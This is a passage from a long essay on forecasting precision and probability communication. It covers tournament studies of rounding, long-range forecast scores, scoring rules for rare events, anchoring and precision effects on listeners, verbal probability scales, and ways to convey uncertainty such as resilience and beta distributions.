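The tournaments also allow a direct test of false precision. If the last digits of a forecast are noise, rounding them off should not make forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into steps and moved every forecast to the middle of its step. With three equal steps, for example, everything above 67% becomes 83%. Three steps stand for the phrases "low", "moderate" and "high confidence", and two for verbs like "we judge", which tell a reader only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not. Then they recalculated the Brier scores. This is how much worse the scores became on the median question:

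| Forecasters | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22% |
| Alone, untrained | 0.2% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Teams, trained | 2.4% | 11% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 55% | 142% |

So vague language loses real information, and the best forecasters lose the most. The average losses are larger still, reaching 562% for superforecasters when their forecasts are rounded to two steps. These percentages overstate the loss, because a superforecaster's error is often tiny to begin with. Suppose a superforecaster gives 2% to something that doesn't happen. Rounding that to about 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven steps, multiplies the error by nearly thirteen, but only raises it from 0.0004 to 0.005.

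A well-designed set of words loses much less accuracy. The official US intelligence scale of 2015 also has seven steps, but the ones at the ends are narrow, with "remote" covering 1% to 5%. Rounding to that scale reduced accuracy on the median question by 0.9% for all forecasters and 1.7% for superforecasters. Alexander prefers percentages because they offer a hundred levels, but this evidence suggests that seven phrases with agreed meanings would keep nearly all of the benefit if readers knew the meanings, which they often don't. Friedman and colleagues describe how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, then wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to be favourable.

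Easy questions accounted for only part of the loss. The study excluded 109,240 forecasts that were nearly certain and made within two weeks of the question closing, then divided the rest into three equal groups by time horizon. Rounding generally reduced accuracy in each group. But the average forecast was made only 76 days ahead, so even the long-range group covered months, not years.

### "23%" against "20%"

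Friedman and colleagues tested how finely people could distinguish probabilities by rounding their forecasts to equal steps and increasing the number of steps until rounding no longer detectably reduced accuracy. For the average superforecaster, that took 11.3 steps, each about nine percentage points wide. A typical forecaster outside that group could use between three and four steps, according to the study's statistical model. Forecasters who had training, worked in teams or answered more questions could use more steps. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the study controlled for forecasters' accuracy.

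With steps nine points wide, 23% and 20% fall in the same step. The study therefore gives no reason to think the three-point difference means anything, even when it comes from an average superforecaster. Most forecasters seemed to know this, since about half of all forecasts were multiples of ten and another quarter were other multiples of five.

The 3 in "23%" may still carry information. A forecaster wavering between 20% and 25% may reasonably write something in between, and rounding discards that information. Failing to detect harm from rounding is also weak evidence that there is none, because the harm would be so small. If the right probability is 23%, saying 20% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0009. Telling the two probabilities apart by counting how often the events happened would take roughly 750 questions to which the forecaster had given 23%. In the LessWrong discussion *Precision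 of sets of forecasts*, a commenter notes that most mathematical uses of forecasts treat 39.845% and 40% as nearly the same.

A forecaster can keep 23% in a spreadsheet and say "about 20%" aloud without losing accuracy. Rounding does more harm near the ends of the scale. Rounding 1% to the nearest ten gives 0%, and rounding 4% to the nearest five gives 5%, which is a quarter higher. When one study rounded superforecasters' forecasts to seven equal steps, those below 14% lost a median of 32% of their accuracy, while those near 50% lost 1%.

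This evidence supports the modest defence of made-up numbers. Practised people who make short-range guesses and get regular scores can tell apart more levels of likelihood than ordinary words express. The evidence gives much less support to a precise guess from a beginner, such as 23%.

### Guessing the parts, and letting a formula decide

Defenders also recommend splitting a hard question into easier ones. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) by comparing direct estimates of a quantity with estimates made by guessing several parts and multiplying them. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with very large answers that people had little idea of, but not on six more familiar ones. They then found the same pattern in experiments with 280 people and ten problems, where splitting often made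 estimates of familiar quantities worse.

That is encouraging for anyone estimating an enormous unfamiliar number. It is only indirect evidence about one-off events, because these quantities had known answers and the researchers had supplied sensible parts. Choosing the parts is a large share of the work, and people are bad at noticing when one is missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw six causes plus "all other problems", and assigned about 8% of failures to the last entry. Another group saw the same list with three of the causes removed. The share those causes had received should have moved to "all other problems", raising it to about 47%, but people gave it 14%.

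Simple formulas have a stronger record. Robyn Dawes collected several comparisons in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An *improper* linear model adds up a few relevant measures using weights that aren't fitted to the data, and often the weights are equal. In one comparison, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon had rated applicants to a graduate programme, and lecturers rated the same students a few years later. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the lecturers' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. An equally weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's earlier college had a correlation of 0.48 with the lecturers' ratings.

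Dawes thought people are good at knowing which factors matter and poor at combining them. The Oregon formula's equal weights were a guess, and it still beat the experts by a wide margin. However, it added up measurements, so the result doesn't support a formula whose inputs are all guesses. Yudkowsky, who welcomed any numerical basis, could cite the result as easily as Alexander could.

Computers can now estimate probabilities by judgement as well as by calculation. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test, and that one system had passed them on questions from public forecasting platforms. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It says some of those questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on standard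 data series rather than judgement about unusual events. *The copier line* describes two more of its objections: the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, and one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. If a model repeats a market price, its accuracy comes from the people who set that price, so its score is weak evidence of its own judgement. But this objection doesn't apply to questions without a market price, and AI forecasters are plainly comparable to the best people on short-range questions.

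### Ten and twenty-five years ahead

Many of the questions that rationalists attach numbers to are about events decades away. Old predictions are a poor guide to how accurate such long-range forecasts are, because most are hard to score. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, they are often too vague to check or depend on information that nobody can find any more. One exception is a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was only about 3% too high.

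Tetlock had a few better ones in a drawer. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked small groups of specialists and educated non-specialists for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last answers came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored them. One set of questions asked which countries would openly become nuclear powers. Another, from 1997 only, asked which would have their borders changed or lose territory to a breakaway state. These are Brier scores on the simple scale:

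| Question | Same frequency for every country | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the comparison column, every country gets the frequency that the researchers later observed. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so beating it after 25 years is a real achievement. On average, nuclear specialists gave 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to the rest. Specialists on borders did no better than non-specialists, and by 25 years both groups were only slightly more accurate than the observed frequency.

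But the frequency gives Sweden the same chance of a nuclear test as Pakistan, so a forecaster can beat it just by knowing which of the two is more likely to test. The data are also thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear result depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, in what turned out to be a fairly quiet period for those subjects.

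The answers also showed a weakness in how people extend a probability over longer periods. If a forecaster gives something a 10% chance of happening in five years and thinks the risk is constant, the chance over 25 years should be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their figure for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. Some may have expected the risk to fall, but Tetlock and colleagues suspect that many stayed too close to their first figure. Anyone can use this calculation to check their own long-range guesses without waiting for the outcome.

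So some long-range guesses contain information. The study can't show how informative guesses about a fast-moving technology are likely to be. It also can't show how accurate small probabilities are, because its scale went up in steps of ten percentage points.

### One per cent or one in a million

Track records help least with small probabilities. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions. In each set the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports anything below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million event.

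F is obviously the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score, and about a hundred million to have the same chance with the *logarithmic score*. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is always zero or below, and higher is better. Someone who gave 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity.

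The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly on that one. On the log score, F's advantage averages 0.0025 on those questions, or 0.000025 over all of them. Chance in which events happen moves a single score by about 0.5, and averaging over many questions divides that effect only by the square root of the number of questions. On the Brier score, F's advantage is even smaller, about 0.0000003 per question. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are rough; an exact calculation gives about two billion forecasts for the log score and two trillion for the Brier score.

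The result depends heavily on the set-up. If F and G answer the *same* questions, most of the effect of luck cancels out, because they get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%. About a hundred thousand questions are then enough under either score. If the questions also cover only events with a true probability below 1%, a little over a thousand are enough.

An even simpler test is to collect every event to which G gave a 1% chance. If 300 independent ones go by and none happens, that is evidence that G's estimates are too high, since the chance of such a run would be only 5% if the figure were right. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong.

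In practice, it is almost impossible to test guesses of very small probabilities. Showing that a forecaster's 1% estimates are too high takes 300 independent events to which that forecaster gave 1%, and Friedman and colleagues had only 380 questions in total, despite collecting 888,328 forecasts. The number of events needed rises as the probability falls. For estimates of one in 10,000 it is about 30,000, and nobody has a list of 30,000 independent near-catastrophes. A forecaster could pass every existing test and still be wrong about such risks by a factor of a hundred.

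Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that overestimating the probability of a rare event barely hurts a forecaster's score, while giving 0% to one that happens incurs an infinite penalty under the log score. They argue that an unsure forecaster therefore does best to report the higher end of the range, which would push published estimates of rare risks upwards.

The log score does penalize the two mistakes unequally. Saying 1% when the true probability is one in a million adds an average of 0.01 to the penalty, and the opposite mistake adds about eight times as much. Under the Brier score, both mistakes add an average of 0.0001. The advice to report the higher end isn't quite right either. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should expect the best score from saying 0.5%, the average of the two. That is the correct probability for a person in that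 position, though it is 5,000 times the lower figure and may look inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the scoring rewards the average, but they would prefer the median as a summary of what such a person believes.

Real forecasters in the tournaments tended to make the opposite mistake to G's. People who said 100% were wrong far too often, and giving an event a 100% chance is the same as giving it a 0% chance of not happening. Changing all the group's forecasts below 14% to 7% improved the log score by 7.5% on the median question. This doesn't show how the same people would estimate a one-in-a-million risk, but it is a reason to doubt that forecasters are usually too reluctant to give low probabilities.

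Tetlock asked his 1997 group how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Proliferation specialists said 5% on average and the others said 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if someone had, and one decade without nuclear use isn't enough to tell which group had the better estimate. Both groups put the chance of nuclear use within a century at about 40%, a forecast that can't be scored until 2097 unless someone uses a nuclear weapon before then.

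## How listeners react to precise numbers

A well-calibrated guess can still mislead the people who hear it. Yudkowsky complained that the collider figures gave an air of authority to shaky reasoning, which is a claim about how listeners react. Psychologists have tested several versions of this claim, including whether any number, even a round one, pulls people's own estimates towards it, and whether people trust an exact number more than a round one. Rounding 23% to 20% removes the exactness, but the number could still influence listeners' estimates.

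### The pull of any number

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who started from 10 and 45% among people who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

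In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman asked 156 Berkeley students to estimate 15 quantities, and found that seeing a number first sometimes changed the estimates greatly. Students who first said whether the Mississippi was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles. The median was 1,500 miles among those who compared it with 2,000 miles, and 800 miles among those who saw no number.

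Anchoring has held up much better than many other findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated four of the questions with 36 groups of people around the world and found anchoring in every group on every question. The estimates of people who saw a high number and people who saw a low one differed least, by 1.17 standard deviations, for the distance from San Francisco to New York, which most people have some idea of. They differed most, by 2.42 standard deviations, for the number of babies born each day in the United States, which most people have almost no idea of.

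The anchors in that project were true statements, though. The researchers told people that Mount Everest was higher than 2,000 feet, rather than asking whether it was. Anchoring is much less reliable when the number has no connection with the question. In one experiment, 207 people predicted what share of a new phone's sales would come from the United States. Their average prediction was 58% when the phone was called P97 and 52% when it was called P17. *Many Labs 2* repeated this with 6,826 people, asking about each person's own region, and the averages were 49.9% and 49.0%.

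That result makes one forecaster's story hard to explain. In a comment on *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a LessWrong post that reviews the replications, the forecaster recalls a workshop where about a dozen people estimated the probability of a future event and could look things up online. Afterwards the organisers revealed that each sheet had a number in the corner, where a page number would go, and that the people with the large number had given estimates around ten times as high as the rest. With so few people, a couple of unusual answers could produce that gap.

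Experiments on whether visibly random numbers anchor people's answers have had mixed results. In a 2003 experiment, 55 business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then said what they would pay for things like wine and a keyboard. Students with higher digits offered much more. Two later teams rolled dice in front of people and found no effect, but they also asked for selling prices instead of buying prices, which may matter. Gelman has handed out slips with numbers that he told his students a computer had picked at random, and he usually found some anchoring.

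*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. At that size, the typical person who saw a high number gives a higher estimate than about 80% of those who saw a low one. The effect stays large after a correction for unpublished failures, but it shrinks or vanishes when the number is random or when people see it only in passing. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, likewise found weaker anchoring when the number was less informative about the answer, and when people felt they knew more about the subject.

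A published guess about war or AI is more like the hint about Everest than a roll of the dice, because the speaker offers it as information. Most listeners know little about the subject, so the guess is likely to influence them strongly. If someone would have put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, but hears an expert say 20% and moves a third of the way toward that figure, she ends up at 8%, four times her original estimate.

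A listener may be right to move her estimate towards a number she hears. The LessWrong post gives the example of someone abducted by aliens, who ask whether their space drive is more or less than 40 million years old. A sensible captive would use that figure when guessing the drive's age. The hint about Everest misled people because hardly anyone would describe a 29,000-foot mountain as higher than 2,000 feet. Similarly, a listener should move some distance towards the guess of someone who knows more. How far she should move depends on how much the speaker knows, which she can't learn from the number itself.

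### Does an exact number pull harder?

In *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*, Janiszewski and Uy (2008) found that people adjust less from a precise anchor than from a round one. They suggested that people adjust in mental steps, which are smaller when the anchor is more precise. A person might count down from $30 in dollars but from $29.75 in quarters, so the same number of steps from $29.75 would produce a smaller adjustment.

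The samples were small. The first study had 43 students, according to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018). Chandler later repeated another of the studies with 120 people and also found the effect, according to FORRT's entry on *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*. There is less support for the explanation that people adjust from an anchor by counting down in steps. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move in one direction away from an anchor, as this explanation would require.

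Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, proposed a different explanation, that people pay attention to exactness when they think somebody chose it. They asked 112 Americans to estimate what shops pay for a DVD drive, given its retail price. Half saw the price at "a major retailer". The others picked three shops and watched a computer appear to calculate the average price. These are the average estimates of what the shops paid:

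| Where the price came from | Retail price $30 | Retail price $29.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer | $21.80 | $25.05 |
| A computer's average | $22.40 | $21.65 |

Taking 25 cents off the retailer's price raised the estimate by more than $3, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations. When the number was the computer's average, how exact it was made no reliable difference.

That fits their theory, but the two versions also differed in another way. An average of three prices usually includes cents, so even someone who thinks computers choose their words would learn nothing from the 75 cents. The groups were also small, with about 28 people in each, and the difference between the retailer and the computer was barely statistically significant.

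In the much larger metastudy, precision was among the factors with small or null effects. It may still matter in some conversations, but the result gives little reason to assume that 23% influences listeners much more than 20% does. The experiments also mostly concern prices and physical quantities, and listeners could react differently to a probability of war.

### Why exactness sounds like knowledge

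An exact number can also mislead by changing what listeners think of the speaker. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer showed people answers to questions, some exact, such as 2,611 miles, and others round, such as 2,600 miles. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, people judged those who gave exact answers to be more confident. In a second experiment, 163 people played a game of guessing the prices of goods. They saw suggestions from audience members, such as "$60" or "$63", and chose which members would advise them in later rounds. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, they clearly preferred members who gave exact prices. The same article warns that charlatans could exploit this preference.

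The philosopher Paul Grice described rules that people follow in conversation and expect others to follow. Speakers should say only what they have grounds to believe, and should give as much detail as the listener needs but no more. A listener who hears an exact figure therefore assumes that the speaker has grounds for that precision and that the precision is useful.

In an example from Zhang and Schwarz, one fan says the winner of a marathon took 2 hours 48 minutes, and another says 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Of 45 people asked, 82% thought the second report was more likely to suggest a close race, because nobody would bother to report hundredths of a second if the winner had been minutes ahead.

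In a test of this idea, people learned that the fifth-ranked basketball player in a list of 110 made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. Those who saw 50% guessed 41% for the eighth-ranked player, and those who saw 50.2% guessed 47%. The extra 0.2 made no reliable difference to guesses about the player ranked 108th, presumably because a fraction of a percentage point is irrelevant to estimates for somebody so far down the list.

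A follow-up shows that what looks like anchoring can involve a lot of reasoning. People who knew nothing about the fifth-ranked player guessed 42% for the 108th. Those who had seen either figure guessed about 33%, so seeing a figure had moved them away from 50%. They had probably reasoned that a player a hundred places lower must be much worse.

Listeners are usually right to take a precise number as a sign of knowledge. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people estimate quantities, those who use more significant figures tend to be both more confident and more accurate. The inference fails when a speaker follows a different convention. A reader on Slate Star Codex defended the ordinary convention, under which people give a number when they have good evidence and say "rather unlikely" when they don't, even if they have the same probability in mind. The reader asked how anyone will tell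 the two cases apart if rationalists say "0.05" in both.

Zhang and Schwarz found in earlier work that precision stops mattering when listeners think the speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't know the subject. So a more precise probability is unlikely to persuade someone who already believes AI researchers are scaremongering.

Too much exactness can make a number less persuasive to experts. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* describes five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs in negotiations over things like houses, jewellery and cars. Amateurs were influenced more by an opening price the more exact it was. Experts were too, but only up to a point, after which more exactness reduced the influence because they took it as a sign of incompetence. A 23.4% probability of war next year might therefore impress the general public but lead an experienced forecaster to doubt the competence of the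 person who gave it.

### What vague words cost

Using words instead of numbers creates a different problem, because people disagree about what the words mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant a chance of about 65%. He later asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what chance they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

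People can misread probability words even when the definitions are published. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. Readers consistently chose figures closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers also varied widely, and the differences were related to their politics and their views on climate change. Someone who doubts climate change can therefore read "very likely" as a fairly weak claim without noticing the mistake.

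When the numerical range appeared next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers' interpretations were closer to the intended meaning and to each other, whatever the readers' politics. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers' interpretations still didn't match the scale perfectly, but the study is good evidence for using words and numbers together.

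*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that probability words are openly vague, while people may take a number as a sign of expertise unless it seems unwarranted. A speaker who says "unlikely" conveys less about the probability but avoids giving a false impression of how they reached it.

Giving a range might let a speaker keep the number and still admit doubt. Many officials and scientists worry that admitting doubt will make the public trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Some people saw only a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming. Others also saw a numerical range or a verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the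 uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words.

That result is reassuring for anyone reporting a measurement, but it's less clear that it carries over to a made-up probability. A range around an immigration figure usually comes from known sources of error, such as the size of a survey, while someone who says "between 5% and 50%" about a catastrophe may have made up both ends. Readers could take the made-up range as seriously as the measured one.

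### "Just a report of my own uncertainty"

In November 2026, Dean Valentine applied the worry about borrowed authority to public statements on AI in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*. Valentine describes a recurring online exchange. An employee of an AI company says there is a 20% chance of AI killing everyone. A critic accuses AI safety people of pretending to have a rigorous scientific model. A rationalist replies that a probability only reports what the speaker believes.

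Valentine thinks the critic has a point. Among rationalists, 20% means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Most other people see a machine-learning researcher as an expert, and the expert probabilities they are used to reading, such as rain forecasts, the odds of surviving an operation and election polls, usually come from well-understood procedures. So they change their minds by more than a guess justifies, and learning afterwards that the number was "just" a subjective probability doesn't undo that.

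If a financial adviser told you that your portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admitted that the figure was a guess, you would probably be angry, even if the adviser had sincerely believed it. You might have invested differently had you known it was a guess.

The example is persuasive but a little unfair to the researcher. Clients pay financial advisers to do calculations, and people seldom pick a figure like 0.05% by feel. A round 20% about something that has never happened gives listeners more reason to suspect a guess. The adviser was also speaking privately to a client who had no reason to ask where the number came from. Valentine offers no experiment on how the public interprets such statements, and the studies of exact numbers don't test this either, because they compare exact figures with round ones and 20% is round.

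Still, the central claim seems right. The definition of subjective probability explains what speakers mean, but it can't change how listeners interpret them. A speaker who knows how people will interpret a statement bears some responsibility for that interpretation. Alexander replies that people can ask how much work went into a number, but that doesn't help someone who has already used it to make a decision.

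Valentine lists four options for such a researcher and admits that none is great. The first is to explain that no good models exist and that researchers disagree on basic assumptions, and then say 20% if forced to give a number. This fails if somebody quotes the number without the explanation. Another is to say "a small but serious chance", which loses the estimate. Kent's experience with "a serious possibility" suggests the loss could be large.

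The researcher could also quote the median answer from a survey of experts, with its error bars. Valentine points out that this is factually correct but isn't the speaker's own view. It may also make the original problem worse, because the median of two thousand guesses, with a narrow margin of error, looks more scientific than one person's 20%. The error bars show how much the median might change if different researchers had answered, but not whether the researchers are right.

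Finally, the researcher could decline to give a number because a probability conveys this kind of uncertainty badly, and say only that the risk is far too high and should be the top policy priority. Valentine thinks this conveys hardly anything. That seems too harsh, since a listener at least learns what the speaker wants done, but someone who disagrees has very little to argue with.

### What a speaker can do

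As the tournament forecasts showed, saying "about 20%" instead of 23% loses almost no accuracy. Rounding avoids whatever extra credit people give to exact numbers, but it barely reduces anchoring. The woman who began at 2% and moved a third of the way towards the expert would end up at 9% after hearing 23% and 8% after hearing 20%.

It is harder to judge whether odds make a guess sound like a guess. One reader of Alexander's 2013 essay preferred "1 in 20" to "0.05", and suggested saying that a computer will break about once in a year and a half. Such wording probably sounds less technical. Binder and colleagues showed that picturing numbers of people helps medical students calculate, but that is a different benefit.

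There is better evidence for saying where a number came from. People gave no extra weight to exact cents when a computer had produced the average, and two sets of experimenters found no anchoring when people had watched the dice roll. Listeners seem able, at least sometimes, to discount a number when they can see that its source is uninformative. But an explanation can make a number more persuasive. In the negotiation experiments, experts stopped objecting to an overly exact price when the seller gave a reason that made the seller seem competent. Researchers who spend five minutes describing the considerations behind "20%" may leave the audience more impressed by the figure, even if none of those considerations determines it. It would help if they added how they chose the number, for example "I weighed these things up and picked a figure that felt right."

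Calling the number a guess should help for the same reason, though the evidence is indirect. The metastudy found that anchoring was weaker when people got some help in resisting it. But warning people about anchoring made no detectable difference in three replications reported by Röseler (2024), with 657 people in total. Neither result comes from labelling an expert's number as a guess. Such a label probably makes listeners trust the number less but doesn't entirely remove its influence.

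A label also has to stay with the number when someone quotes it, and Valentine objected that the full explanation might not. A reporter can easily drop a separate sentence about the lack of good models and keep the 20%. The warning in "My guess is about 20%" is harder to drop because it is in the same short clause as the number, though headline writers will sometimes drop it anyway.

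## Can one number show how little is known?

Critics object that a probability alone leaves out information a listener needs, because a well-informed person and an ignorant one can both say 50%. Saying "My guess is about 20%" makes clear that the number is a guess, but not whether it rests on years of study or two seconds' thought.

### Three coins at 50%

Alexander answered this objection on Astral Codex Ten in 2024 by comparing three cases. The first is a fair coin, and the second is a coin that you suspect is biased, though you don't know which way. The third is an unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or a US presidential election, whose outcomes somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you which is which. The chance of heads is 50% in all three cases, though you know a lot about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. He concludes that a probability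 describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of knowledge behind it.

He thinks ordinary speech works the same way. He would say "no" if you asked whether vaccines cause autism, and also if you asked whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of excellent studies support his answer about vaccines, but he gives the answer about monkey blood because nobody has ever suggested that it causes autism. He has little patience with demands for "meta-probabilities", or probabilities of probabilities, which he considers poorly defined except in toy situations.

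He is right about a single toss. If a ticket pays $1 on heads, 50 cents is a fair price for it in all three cases. But the answers differ for two tosses. A fair coin comes up heads twice in a row 25% of the time. If the suspect coin always lands on the same side and you don't know which, the chance of two heads is 50%. Someone who writes down only "50%" for each coin leaves out something they knew, the chance of two heads, which is itself an ordinary probability.

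### What three heads do to an estimate

Suppose a casino inspector and a visitor both put a coin's chance of heads at 50%. The inspector has evidence worth 1,000 tosses, half of them heads. The visitor has no evidence and treats every possible bias as equally likely, as in titotal's coin puzzle. Statisticians describe such beliefs with a *beta distribution*, a curve over the possible biases. It has two settings, *a* and *b*, which work like counts of heads and tails. The inspector's curve is Beta(500, 500) and the visitor's is Beta(1, 1). After some new tosses,

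chance of heads = (a + new heads) / (a + b + new tosses)

Three heads in a row raise the inspector's estimate to 503/1,003, or 50.1%, and the visitor's to 4/5, or 80%. The inspector would need 1,500 heads in a row to reach 80%. The formula assumes the coin's bias never changes, though a real inspector would suspect a swapped coin long before then. The two curves differ even before the first flip, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points for the inspector and 29 for the visitor.

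The physicist E. T. Jaynes extended this idea from coins to any statement A. He considered propositions of the form "the probability of A is p, whatever else you may have been told", and spread belief over all the values of p from 0 to 1. If f(p) is the weight on each value, the ordinary probability is the average:

P(A) = ∫ p × f(p) dp

The LessWrong post *The Ap distribution* (2024) applies this to a fair coin and to a coin that always lands on the same unknown side. For the fair coin, all the weight is at 50%, and no run of tosses will move it. For the other, half the weight is at 0% and half at 100%, so a single toss shows which side it always lands on. You know beforehand that this toss will move your estimate from 50% to either 0% or 100%, but you can't predict which, because if you could, you should already have changed your estimate.

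Readers of the post disagreed about whether this adds anything. One said that textbooks already do the same thing by treating a coin's bias as an unknown quantity. Another said that probabilities for whole sequences of tosses contain all the information needed. A third defended Jaynes's version as a way of compressing evidence, since people can remember only the curve and still know how much to change their estimate when new evidence arrives. They were mostly arguing about notation. The idea is well defined, at least for coins, and statisticians use it every day.

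It also explains two earlier positions in the dispute. The reader who in 2013 defended giving numbers only when the evidence is good was thinking of Jaynes's distribution, and wanted "0.05" for a narrow curve and "rather unlikely" for a wide one. Karnofsky's robustness is roughly how narrow the curve is. His coin and his business investment both had a 50% chance of paying off, but new information could change only the business estimate by much.

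Alexander's complaint has more force for a war next year than for a coin toss. A coin has a bias that many tosses would reveal, but next year happens only once, so it is unclear what quantity the curve would cover.

### Saying how far the number might move

Gregory Lewis proposed a version that avoids this problem in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He keeps the precise figure and adds an estimate of its *resilience*, meaning how little he expects it to change. For example, he might put the chance that the UN declares a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and add that another five hours of work would probably change his estimate by 6 points. He might also say he is 95% sure a group of superforecasters would settle between 0% and 45%.

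Lewis dislikes rounding 12% to 10% because the error carries into every later calculation. But avoiding that error gains him little when five hours' work might change the 12% to 6% or 18%. It is more useful to say that the estimate might move by 6 points, and he can test this by doing the work. If he does so for many guesses, he will find out whether his estimates usually move more than he expected. He couldn't learn this if he had said only "12%, but I'm very unsure".

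A number can also be resilient because no more evidence is available. Suppose an astronomer puts the chance of life elsewhere in our galaxy at 30%. She has read everything on the subject and doesn't expect another week of reading to change her estimate. By Lewis's test her guess is very solid, although she knows very little. Asking what better forecasters would say doesn't help much if they have no further evidence either. She would do better to say what would change her estimate, for instance that more reading wouldn't but a new telescope might move it to 5% or 90%.

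All this takes more words, and Lewis accepts that it isn't always worth it. Someone telling a friend when they'll be back from town doesn't need to add how much an hour's thought would change the estimate.

### The Ellsberg urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that makes many people want more than one number to describe uncertainty. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown mixture. You win $100 if you draw a ball of the winning colour. When that colour is red, many people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture, and the same people still prefer that urn when the winning colour is black.

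No single probability can explain both choices. If you prefer the known urn for red, you seem to think the unknown urn has less than a 50% chance of giving you red. If you also prefer the known urn for black, you seem to think the same about black. But the ball must be one or the other, so the two chances have to add up to 100%.

People may suspect that whoever filled the unknown urn wants them to lose, or expect to feel foolish if they lose a bet they didn't understand. They may also judge each bet by its worst case, which is an urn with no red balls if they bet on red, or no black balls if they bet on black.

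You can remove the worry about the mixture by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. You then have exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. The same is true of Alexander's mystery process if somebody assigned the labels at random. The 50% then comes from the labelling and is as well founded as the fair coin's, so the example doesn't really show what to say when you know nothing. The labels "war" and "no war" aren't assigned at random, so this reasoning can't justify giving war a 50% chance.

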